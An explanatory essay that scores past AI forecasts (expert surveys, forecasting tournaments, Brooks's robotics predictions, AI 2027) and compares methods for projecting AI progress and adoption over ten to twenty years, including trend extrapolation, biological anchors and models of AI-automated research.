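Forecasts about single tasks are easier to score than forecasts about "every task". In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a median of 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than 1,000 researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, with a median answer of about 2054.

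AI solved many such problems in 2026. The 2023 wording required the AI to work without further human input, so the Riemann hypothesis may not count, because Alpöge proved it together with Claude. But OpenAI's model worked on its thousands of problems mostly from a single prompt. The median forecast was about 28 years too late for an event that was less than two years away.

A forecast can be reasonable even if its median is far off. Todd gave a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by December 2027, and things with a 7% chance do happen. The order in which researchers expected events is harder to defend. In 2023 they expected machines to be able to wire a new house before machines could routinely prove theorems fit for a top journal. When they named jobs that would be among the last to be automated, they chose computing and mathematical work more often than any other category.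 AI has in fact advanced first in programming and mathematics, while home robots still can't reliably do chores. Perhaps people see the difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of other jobs.

By 2023, researchers had already corrected some of their 2016 forecasts, giving later dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, and an earlier date for automating AI researchers.

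The survey's definition makes it easier to show that researchers' forecasts were too late than that they were too early. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could make AI do it within a year if it chose to. If AI does a task well before the predicted date, the forecast was too late. But if no robot folds laundry as fast as a shop worker by the predicted date, the forecast may still be right, because perhaps no laboratory tried.

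### Contests that can score errors in both directions

Forecasting contests avoid that problem by asking people to predict a score, a price or an event on a fixed date. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters (people whose probability forecasts had proved accurate in earlier contests). Three years later, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, which the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises.

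AI Digest, a website that explains AI, ran a shorter contest on what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes the 421 entrants as mostly early in their careers and very bullish about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

The table gives the median forecasts from both contests, except for the Olympiad, where the percentages are the probabilities people gave.

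| Question | Forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (2022 tournament) | 2.3% superforecasters, 8.6% specialists | Happened in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Cybench, professional hacking puzzles, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
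| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem, 2025 (AI Digest) | 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 (2022 tournament) | $4.50 superforecasters, $3.50 specialists | $7.50 | Too fast |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 (2022 tournament) | 320,000 tonnes superforecasters, 600,000 specialists | 10,000 tonnes | Too fast |

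Specialists forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters, giving the actual results on the Olympiad and three benchmarks an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7%. But specialists were further off on hydrogen and carbon capture, because there too they expected faster progress than superforecasters did. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

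Entrants in AI Digest's survey predicted most benchmark results well, partly because many of them answered after OpenAI's surprising o3 results were known. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, this was already higher than the earlier entrants' median forecast for the end of 2025, a year later.

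Even these enthusiasts underestimated how fast revenue would grow. Many assumed it would double or triple in a year, according to Epoch AI's review of their written explanations, but it grew almost fivefold.

### Forecasts made after the boom began

Experts continued to underestimate AI even after seeing this happen. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a standing panel, LEAP, with over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in the first rounds, only 23% of the experts predicted that models would nearly solve FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Models scored 94% on it in September 2026.

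The panel's forecasts were still too slow the following spring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to rise from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

In October 2026, Todd, who sits on the panel, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading the company heads' six-month promises as six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

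His own forecast for FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026, and he gives two reasons for the miss. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he extrapolated in percentage points. On a hard benchmark, going from 2% to 4% can take about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecast that turns a two-point gain into two more points each year will soon be far too low.

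*AI 2027*, the scenario in which AI takes over AI research, by contrast predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures with events and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They revised the estimate to about 75% in July. At 75%, a development that the scenario places two years after its publication would take two years and eight months.

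Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own predictions, and the overall score depends on how they combine the results. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February as well. The result of one comparison, of time horizons, is either 104% or 66%, because the graph they originally published contained an error. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

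Even so, a scenario that many readers took for science fiction has been closer to events than most expert panels. It described the single course its writers thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so they expected events to happen later than it described.

### A percentage that was not a probability

In its broadest question, about the state of AI in 2030, LEAP gave panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

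The panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, which can differ from the probability of the scenario itself. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that 15% would choose it even if it did not. That expert would expect a share of 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%. Another expert, who thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance but expects the panel to be slow to recognise it, could give the same answer.

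The institute corrected the wording of its report after readers pointed this out. It had asked the roundabout question because nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" unless somebody rules on whether it happened. But nobody can now tell from the answers what the experts believed, and some panellists probably misread the question in the same way as the institute had in its report.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s …* (2025) also criticises the choice of scenarios, arguing that even the slow one is extremely aggressive. In the slow scenario, household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030. Forecasters who expected less progress than that had no better option than "slow", and the descriptions may have shifted everyone's forecasts towards faster progress.

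In the spring of 2026, the panel's median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it comes before 2100, which the experts thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, their estimated chance that AGI will have arrived reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

### Cars and robots

Rodney Brooks has kept the longest public scorecard on machines that move. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about driverless cars, robots and space travel, most of them in the form "no earlier than" or "by" a certain year. He marks them every January and plans to continue until 2050. Many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic, but in his eighth review he judges that the predictions have held up pretty well and that he was, overall, a little too optimistic.

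In 2025 he added the mark "hemming and hawing" because of driverless taxis. It means that something seems to have arrived but depends on human help that the companies don't disclose.

Brooks's standard for calling a car driverless is arguably too strict. Waymo's remote agents advise the cars but do not steer them. Airline pilots also take advice from the ground, and we still say they are flying the plane. Brooks also judges his own forecasts, and a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early, so a stricter definition of "driverless" makes his prediction less likely to fail.

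Brooks can answer that the companies promised cars that need no human help. It makes sense to score two events separately: the arrival of a paid service with nobody at the wheel, which has happened, and the arrival of a car that never needs a person on call, which has not. The executives' predictions that Brooks charted score badly whichever event is used.

Forecasters with no commercial stake may be doing better on driverless cars. In 2025 LEAP's median expert expected driverless vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The share would have to slightly more than double every year. Waymo's fleet roughly doubled in the year or so to late 2026, so the forecast is not obviously too fast, though doubling gets harder as the fleet grows.

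Sellers and outsiders still make very different forecasts for humanoid robots. Brooks cites a chief executive who predicts that the robots will be in 10% of American households by 2030.

### Why the errors run in opposite directions

The usual summary, that people underestimate AI software and overestimate self-driving cars and robots, is roughly right, but the forecasts came from different kinds of forecasters. Most of the benchmark forecasts came from panels with no product to promote, whereas the famous promises about self-driving cars came from the people building them.

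Comparing only forecasts from people who sell the product removes much of that problem. According to Todd, the heads of AI companies also made predictions about software that were too early, but usually by months, while car executives were off by years. Having a stake in the product seems to make people promise too soon in both fields, but the size of the error depends on the field.

The 2022 tournament also supports this, because the same people, under the same rules, underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated it on hydrogen and carbon capture. Somebody has to pay for a hydrogen plant, build it and connect it to a power supply before the price can fall. But physical products can sometimes advance quickly. Brooks admits that he did not foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later.

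Experts' forecasts appear to vary little with where they work. *Introducing LEAP* compares the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, and finds significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons (about 8%), not far above the 5% expected by chance. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at one of the five leading companies, so the result is weak evidence about the staff of those companies.

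The choice of questions probably exaggerates the pattern. People who build a benchmark want one that current models fail, so scores start near zero and can only rise, and companies then train their models to do well on it. Contests also contain few questions about whether hospitals or schools will work differently, because those are hard to settle within a year. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

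The many forecasts that were too slow are also not independent, so a dozen of them should count as closer to one miss than to twelve. If progress sped up in 2024 and most forecasters assumed that it would not last, that one mistake would make them wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at the same time.

All three explanations therefore have some truth, but the field looks the most important. In one tournament the same people made opposite errors, which their commercial interests can't easily explain. The evidence is thin, because this comparison rests on a handful of questions and none of the physical ones was about AI.

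### From 18 months to 20 years

Forecasters who were accurate over 18 months may not be accurate over longer periods. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to improve at its present rate until it can do all office work in 2032, and another expects the same rate until 2029 and then a long stall. Their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 are identical, so a planner can't use scores from those years to decide which of them to believe about 2046.

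In these contests, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions has had little connection to their long-term views. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions that had been resolved was unrelated to people's views on risks over the rest of the century. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later.

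Even a correct trend becomes unreliable when extended far into the future. Suppose some measure of ability doubles every four months, and a forecaster overestimates the doubling time by 10%. After 18 months the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.3, which most judges would call a success. After 20 years it is too low by a factor of more than 40, even if the doubling continues, and few trends last that long.

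Eighteen months of fast progress can be misleading, as driverless cars have already shown. No vehicle finished DARPA's desert race in March 2004, but five finished the next one 19 months later. Anyone scoring forecasts over that period would have concluded that people were far too cautious about driverless cars, yet the first driverless taxi service for the public came 15 years after the second race.

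## Methods for estimating change over ten to twenty years

Nobody can yet check AI forecasts for 2036 or 2046 against outcomes, so a planner has to judge them by the methods used to make them. Forecasters can extend a trend, compare AI with earlier technologies, model computing power, or simulate AI research. Each method's result depends largely on one or two assumptions that can't be checked yet either.

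### Extending a trend

METR estimated that the distance Tesla's cars drive between interventions doubles every 20 months. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold in ten years. Time horizons in software have recently doubled roughly every four months. At that rate, they would double 30 times in ten years and grow about a billion-fold.

The best models can now finish tasks that take a person a week of work. If that length kept doubling every four months, after ten years it would reach about 20 million years of full-time work, several times the labour that went into the Apollo programme. Long before then, growth will slow or the measure will stop being meaningful. If the doubling time lengthens from four months to 20 after two years, the total growth over ten years is about 1,800-fold. If it lengthens after four years, the total is about 50,000-fold. When growth slows therefore matters more to the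 estimate than measuring today's rate accurately.

A coming slowdown is hard to detect in the data. Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which growth slows as the technology approaches a ceiling. On the standard S-curve, a technology at 5% of its ceiling has little more than four doublings left, but its growth rate is only 5% lower than at the start. That difference is too small to notice in measurements as noisy as METR's.

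Looking at what drives a trend can help show whether it will last. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Fivefold growth for another ten years would multiply it by ten million. American spending on data centres is already about 2.5% of GDP, so even spending the whole of GDP would multiply that spending by only 40. Chips would then have to provide about 240,000 times more computing power per dollar, unless companies used a much larger share of their chips for a single training run. The growth in computing power will almost certainly slow before 2036, although better algorithms could keep AI's abilities growing.

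Trends can also last because people plan around them. Moore's law began as an observation about how many components fit on a chip. The industry then used it as a schedule, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### Choosing a comparison

A forecaster can also start from a reference class, a group of similar past cases. For example, the time earlier technologies took to spread can be used to estimate when AI will do most of the bookkeeping for small firms. More than half of American adults owned a smartphone six years after the first iPhone, and six years from ChatGPT's launch in 2022 gives 2028. Electric motors took nearly forty years to supply half of factory power, which gives about 2060.

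The starting date matters as much as the class. By 2008, hospitals had been able to buy computerised record systems for decades, but only about one American hospital in ten had even a basic one. The government began subsidising them in 2009, and by 2015 more than eight in ten had one. Adoption was fast if measured from the subsidy, but among the slowest if measured from the first working system.

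When past technologies are used to estimate how long AI will take to spread, the best protection against biased selection is to choose cases that faced the same obstacle, before looking at how long they took. For example, factories that needed new buildings are a poor match for a bookkeeping program, which needs none. Phones are also a poor match, because a firm has to trust the program with its tax return. Even so, two reasonable people could choose sets of cases that give dates a decade apart.

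A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace can estimate the chance of an event with no precedent, such as AI that can do every job. After n failed attempts, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is m/(n + m + 1). If each of the 70 years since AI research began in 1956 counts as a failed attempt, the chance of success within ten years is 12%. If each tenfold increase in training power counts instead, there have been about 25 attempts, and ten years of fivefold annual growth would add seven, for a chance of 21%. Neither calculation takes into account what AI can do today, so they are at best a starting point.

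### Computing power and the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, finished the most influential forecast of the next kind, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate how much calculation a human brain does each second. Cotra used about 10¹⁵ operations.
2. Estimate how much computing it would take to train a model of comparable power. Cotra weighed several "anchors", from the amount of calculation a brain does while growing up to the amount that all of evolution took.
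3. Reduce the requirement each year, because better algorithms need less computing.
4. Project how much computing the richest project could afford each year.
5. Find the year in which the affordable amount passes the required amount.

Because each input was a range, the result was a probability distribution, with a median of about 2050. Two years later, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis with updated trends and a central estimate of around 2030.

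Progress in algorithms explains much of the change. Cotra had assumed that the computing needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Over six years, the computing needed would fall about fivefold at the first rate and about 500-fold at the second.

Critics mostly attacked the first two steps. Plausible estimates of the brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, a 10,000-fold spread. That spread moves the predicted date by 16 years if affordable training power, counting better algorithms, grows tenfold every four years, but by only four years if it grows tenfold every year. Faster progress has therefore made the model's least certain number less important.

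It has not helped with a more basic problem, which is that having as much computing power as a brain doesn't mean knowing how to train an AI with it. The report assumed this link without demonstrating it. Sarma and colleagues add that no independent team has systematically replicated the model, and that it could do little to change the views of people who began with different beliefs about the brain. The model also gives one date for AI in general, which is of little use to somebody asking about kitchens or hospitals.

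### The AI Futures Model

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added the feedback loop from AI to AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, built on this idea in a model it published in December 2025. The model simulates a leading AI company as AI takes over first its coding and then its choice of experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. It tracks several milestones:

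- Automated Coder: the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human team without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

At first the group dated the Automated Coder by extending METR's time horizons. The difficulty was that nobody knows what time horizon such a system would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives, AI companies' revenue and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They prefer uplift, and give a simple version of the calculation:

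months to go = d × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for the current uplift (U₀), 20 for the uplift at which AI could replace the programmers (U₁), and 5 months for the gain, which is uplift minus one, to double (d). The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. His estimates therefore imply that AI could replace the programmers in May 2028.

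The formula's inputs are uncertain. METR's trial of programmers suggested an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because of who took part. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4 in an April survey. If today's uplift is 1.2, the forecast moves to May 2029. Kokotajlo also relied on staff surveys for the doubling time, and these may be unreliable because programmers have misjudged their own speed before.

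The group's medians moved as follows. The last row is for a harder milestone than the others.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

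The medians hide a great deal of uncertainty. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

The April change came from both data and judgement. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how fast time horizons double from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

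The November change came mainly from a single report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that an index of the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On that guess, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which alone would make the pace about 1.7 times the old one.

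Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that figure of 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given an effect that large less than a 4% chance of appearing by November. In the simulated futures that matched it, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. On 10 November, the forecasters all said this milestone would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

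When an event occurs that was very unlikely under a model, the model may be wrong. Selecting the few runs that match the event keeps the rest of the model's structure, including whatever caused the error. The group examined what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. The agreement among the group's methods is less reassuring than it looks because several of them depend on the same recent speed-up at one company.

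The measurement is uncertain too. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4, which reduces AI's part to about 1.3 by the calculation above. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. METR's finding is still good reason to expect faster progress than the group did in August. It supports a particular year less strongly, especially since Kokotajlo's forecast moved from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025 and later moved back.

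### If AI does the research

Forecasters who estimate each field separately assume that robots, drugs and software each improve at their own pace. If AI automates AI research, one burst of progress could speed up all of them. The largest disagreement about the next twenty years is whether this will happen.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's finding implies. Better models come from more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows as before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and experiments, which use scarce chips. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of the work done, so the work must speed up four- to ninefold. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up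 the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold speed-up. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up.

Cotra takes this as evidence that AI already does an enormous amount of the research. The same calculation also shows how much a shortage of experiments limits research, since ten times as much work only doubles progress. Faster thinking would probably help even less in a field whose experiments take months on a hospital ward or a building site.

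The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that models' inability to keep learning on the job was a huge bottleneck. On 13 November 2026, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because of mathematics, where models can test an answer and try again. He thinks AI research is similar, because it is possible to measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error.

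One critic argued that most of the work is choosing a measure that can't be gamed and building the data behind it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that several measures, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, capture general ability. He also commissioned a study of how training improved between 2019 and 2026, which found that better data explained more of the gain than better model designs did. But the data improved mostly through filtering and generating text with machines, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This is a fair answer for language models, though it doesn't help with facts that nobody has recorded.

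Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the strongest case that slower fields would follow AI research. An AI that was superhuman at AI research might invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. Today's models need huge numbers of examples, so using them to automate every job would seem to require years of recordings. The new method could carry over to other work even if it was developed in a data centre. For example, the program that mastered chess by playing itself used the same learning method to master Go.

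Forethought, a research group, accepts that the need for data would slow this process. Models now learn mainly from human work, which doesn't cover techniques that AI has yet to invent. However, a delay that lengthens every step by the same proportion doesn't stop progress from accelerating. If successive improvements take 12 months, then 6, then 3 and so on, the series finishes in two years. If each takes 50% longer, it finishes in three. Progress would not accelerate if each step took longer than the last. Forethought concedes that a shortage of computing power could plausibly have that effect, because some new methods work well only in larger training runs.

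Some doubt that the loop would reach the rest of the economy so easily. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that the data for most work outside programming will exist only once people use AI throughout the economy. An AI that improved itself in isolation would do better on benchmarks but might not improve at anything else.

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) expects AI to improve itself soon but physical change to take much longer. It estimates that self-improvement will arrive between 2028 and 2032, that generally useful robots will follow two to three years later, and that factories will then need another three to five years to switch to making robots. If the robot industry then doubled every year, it would take ten more years to grow a thousandfold. Even this timeline assumes very fast construction by historical standards.

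In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil is doubtful because he thinks there is too little evidence that AI could keep finding large improvements with a fixed stock of chips and data. His median estimate for full automation is 2040.

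By the standards of this subject, 20% and 50% are close, and someone planning for 2046 would prepare for much the same things under either. Erdil also expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. For slow fields, the disagreement matters most where machines' inefficient learning is the obstacle, as in robotics, and less where people must wait to see what happens to a patient or a bridge.

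### Two fields, stage by stage

Estimating each stage separately shows where the disagreement matters. The inputs below are illustrative guesses for two fields: bookkeeping for small firms, which is digital, and using robots to lift and move care home residents, which is physical and needs safety approval.

Capability means AI does the job reliably in tests. Validation means convincing regulators, insurers or clients. Adoption runs from validation until AI does most of the work. Each entry gives a median in years, followed in brackets by an 80% range from half to twice the median.

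| Stage | Bookkeeping | Lifting residents |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 (0.5–2) | 7 (3.5–14) |
| Validation | 1 (0.5–2) | 4 (2–8) |
| Adoption | 6 (3–12) | 12 (6–24) |
| Total | 8 (5–14) | 25 (16–39) |

The totals come from modeling the length of each stage as a skewed (lognormal) distribution, independent of the others. The three medians for lifting add up to 23 years, but the total's median is 25 because a stage can overrun by much more than it can finish early. The total's range is narrower than the sum of the three ranges (11.5 to 46 years) because all three stages are unlikely to go very well or very badly together. If one cause, such as public distrust, delayed all three, the range would be closer to that sum.

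Measured by variance, adoption accounts for about 95% of the uncertainty in bookkeeping and nearly 70% in lifting. The next table shows how the median changes if AI shortens one stage.

| Change | Bookkeeping, years | Lifting residents, years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 25 |
| Capability arrives at once | 7 | 17 |
| Validation takes half as long | 8 | 23 |
| Adoption takes half as long | 5 | 19 |
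| All three take half as long | 4 | 12 |

A breakthrough in AI research would hardly change the date for bookkeeping, since the capability is already close, but it would matter a great deal for care homes. With the original inputs, robots have about a one-in-four chance of doing most of the lifting in care homes by late 2046. If the capability arrived immediately, the chance would be about two in three. Two people, one who accepts Patel's argument and one who accepts Erdil's, could therefore agree about accountants but plan very differently for care workers.

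The sum is imprecise because stages overlap and some work is repeated. Some care homes would try robots while others waited for approval, which would shorten the total. Early use would also reveal faults that send engineers back to the first stage, which would lengthen it. Anyone making a real estimate should also consult experts on each stage, since a roboticist may know little about how care homes buy equipment.

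### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for, and then naming in advance the observations that would change the plan. Defence planners already work this way when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Two of the triggers below come from RAND: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI doing more than half of AI research. The other thresholds are illustrative.

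| Scenario | Trigger | Revision to the stage estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds itself up | AI does over half of AI research, and outside assessors find progress at three times the old rate | Shorten capability, most of all for robots |
| Able AI, slow adoption | AI completes software projects of several weeks, while productivity barely rises | Shorten capability but keep the adoption estimates |
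| The trend bends | Time horizons take more than a year to double, or investment falls sharply | Lengthen capability, and rely more on older technologies as a guide |

RAND's triggers are already close to being met. If models can do a week's work and the amount they can do doubles every 3.6 months, they will be able to do about four weeks' work by mid-2027, though only at a 50% success rate. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task may not mean doing all of it, so anyone tracking this trigger should define "leads" before the figure reaches 50%.

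Different decisions need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety rules should respond to capabilities, since a dangerous capability can do harm before many people use it, while job training can respond to changes in employment. A college that closed its accountancy course because of a benchmark result might repeat the mistake of a hospital that stopped training radiologists in 2016. On the fastest timelines, however, several triggers might occur within months, and by then it would be too late to begin preparing.

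### Politics and culture

The methods that have best predicted AI capabilities are much worse at predicting how people will respond to them. Like Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *AI 2027* has been more accurate about technology than about society. It predicted that China's government would bring the country's leading AI projects together by mid-2026, but by August there was no sign of that.

Benchmark scores are easier to forecast than laws, partly because a score reflects the work of thousands of engineers and billions of dollars of chips, so individual surprises tend to average out. A law may depend on a few votes. California took Waymo's cars off the state's freeways with a single order in November, and nobody could have predicted the date from trends in crash rates. People also react to forecasts. If enough voters believe that AI will take their jobs by 2030, they may elect a government that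 prevents it, whereas predicting a benchmark score gives nobody a reason to stop it from rising.

Cultural change is harder still to forecast, because there is often nothing to count. A forecaster can measure whether a robot lifts a resident safely, but whether families will think it decent to leave a parent with one depends on attitudes that may change within a few years or not at all. Sarma and colleagues suggest that fiction and role-playing exercises can help people imagine such breaks with the past, and note that novelists described cyberspace and ubiquitous social media before either existed. However, successful predictions are easy to remember, and nobody has counted how many novels predicted wrongly.

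This weakness mostly affects estimates of adoption, the largest stage in both examples above. Conditional forecasts, which RAND also recommends, avoid part of the problem. A forecaster can estimate how quickly hospitals would use AI alone if American insurers paid for scans that no doctor has read, and how quickly if they refused, without guessing which will happen. Health officials could then see how much depends on their own decision.
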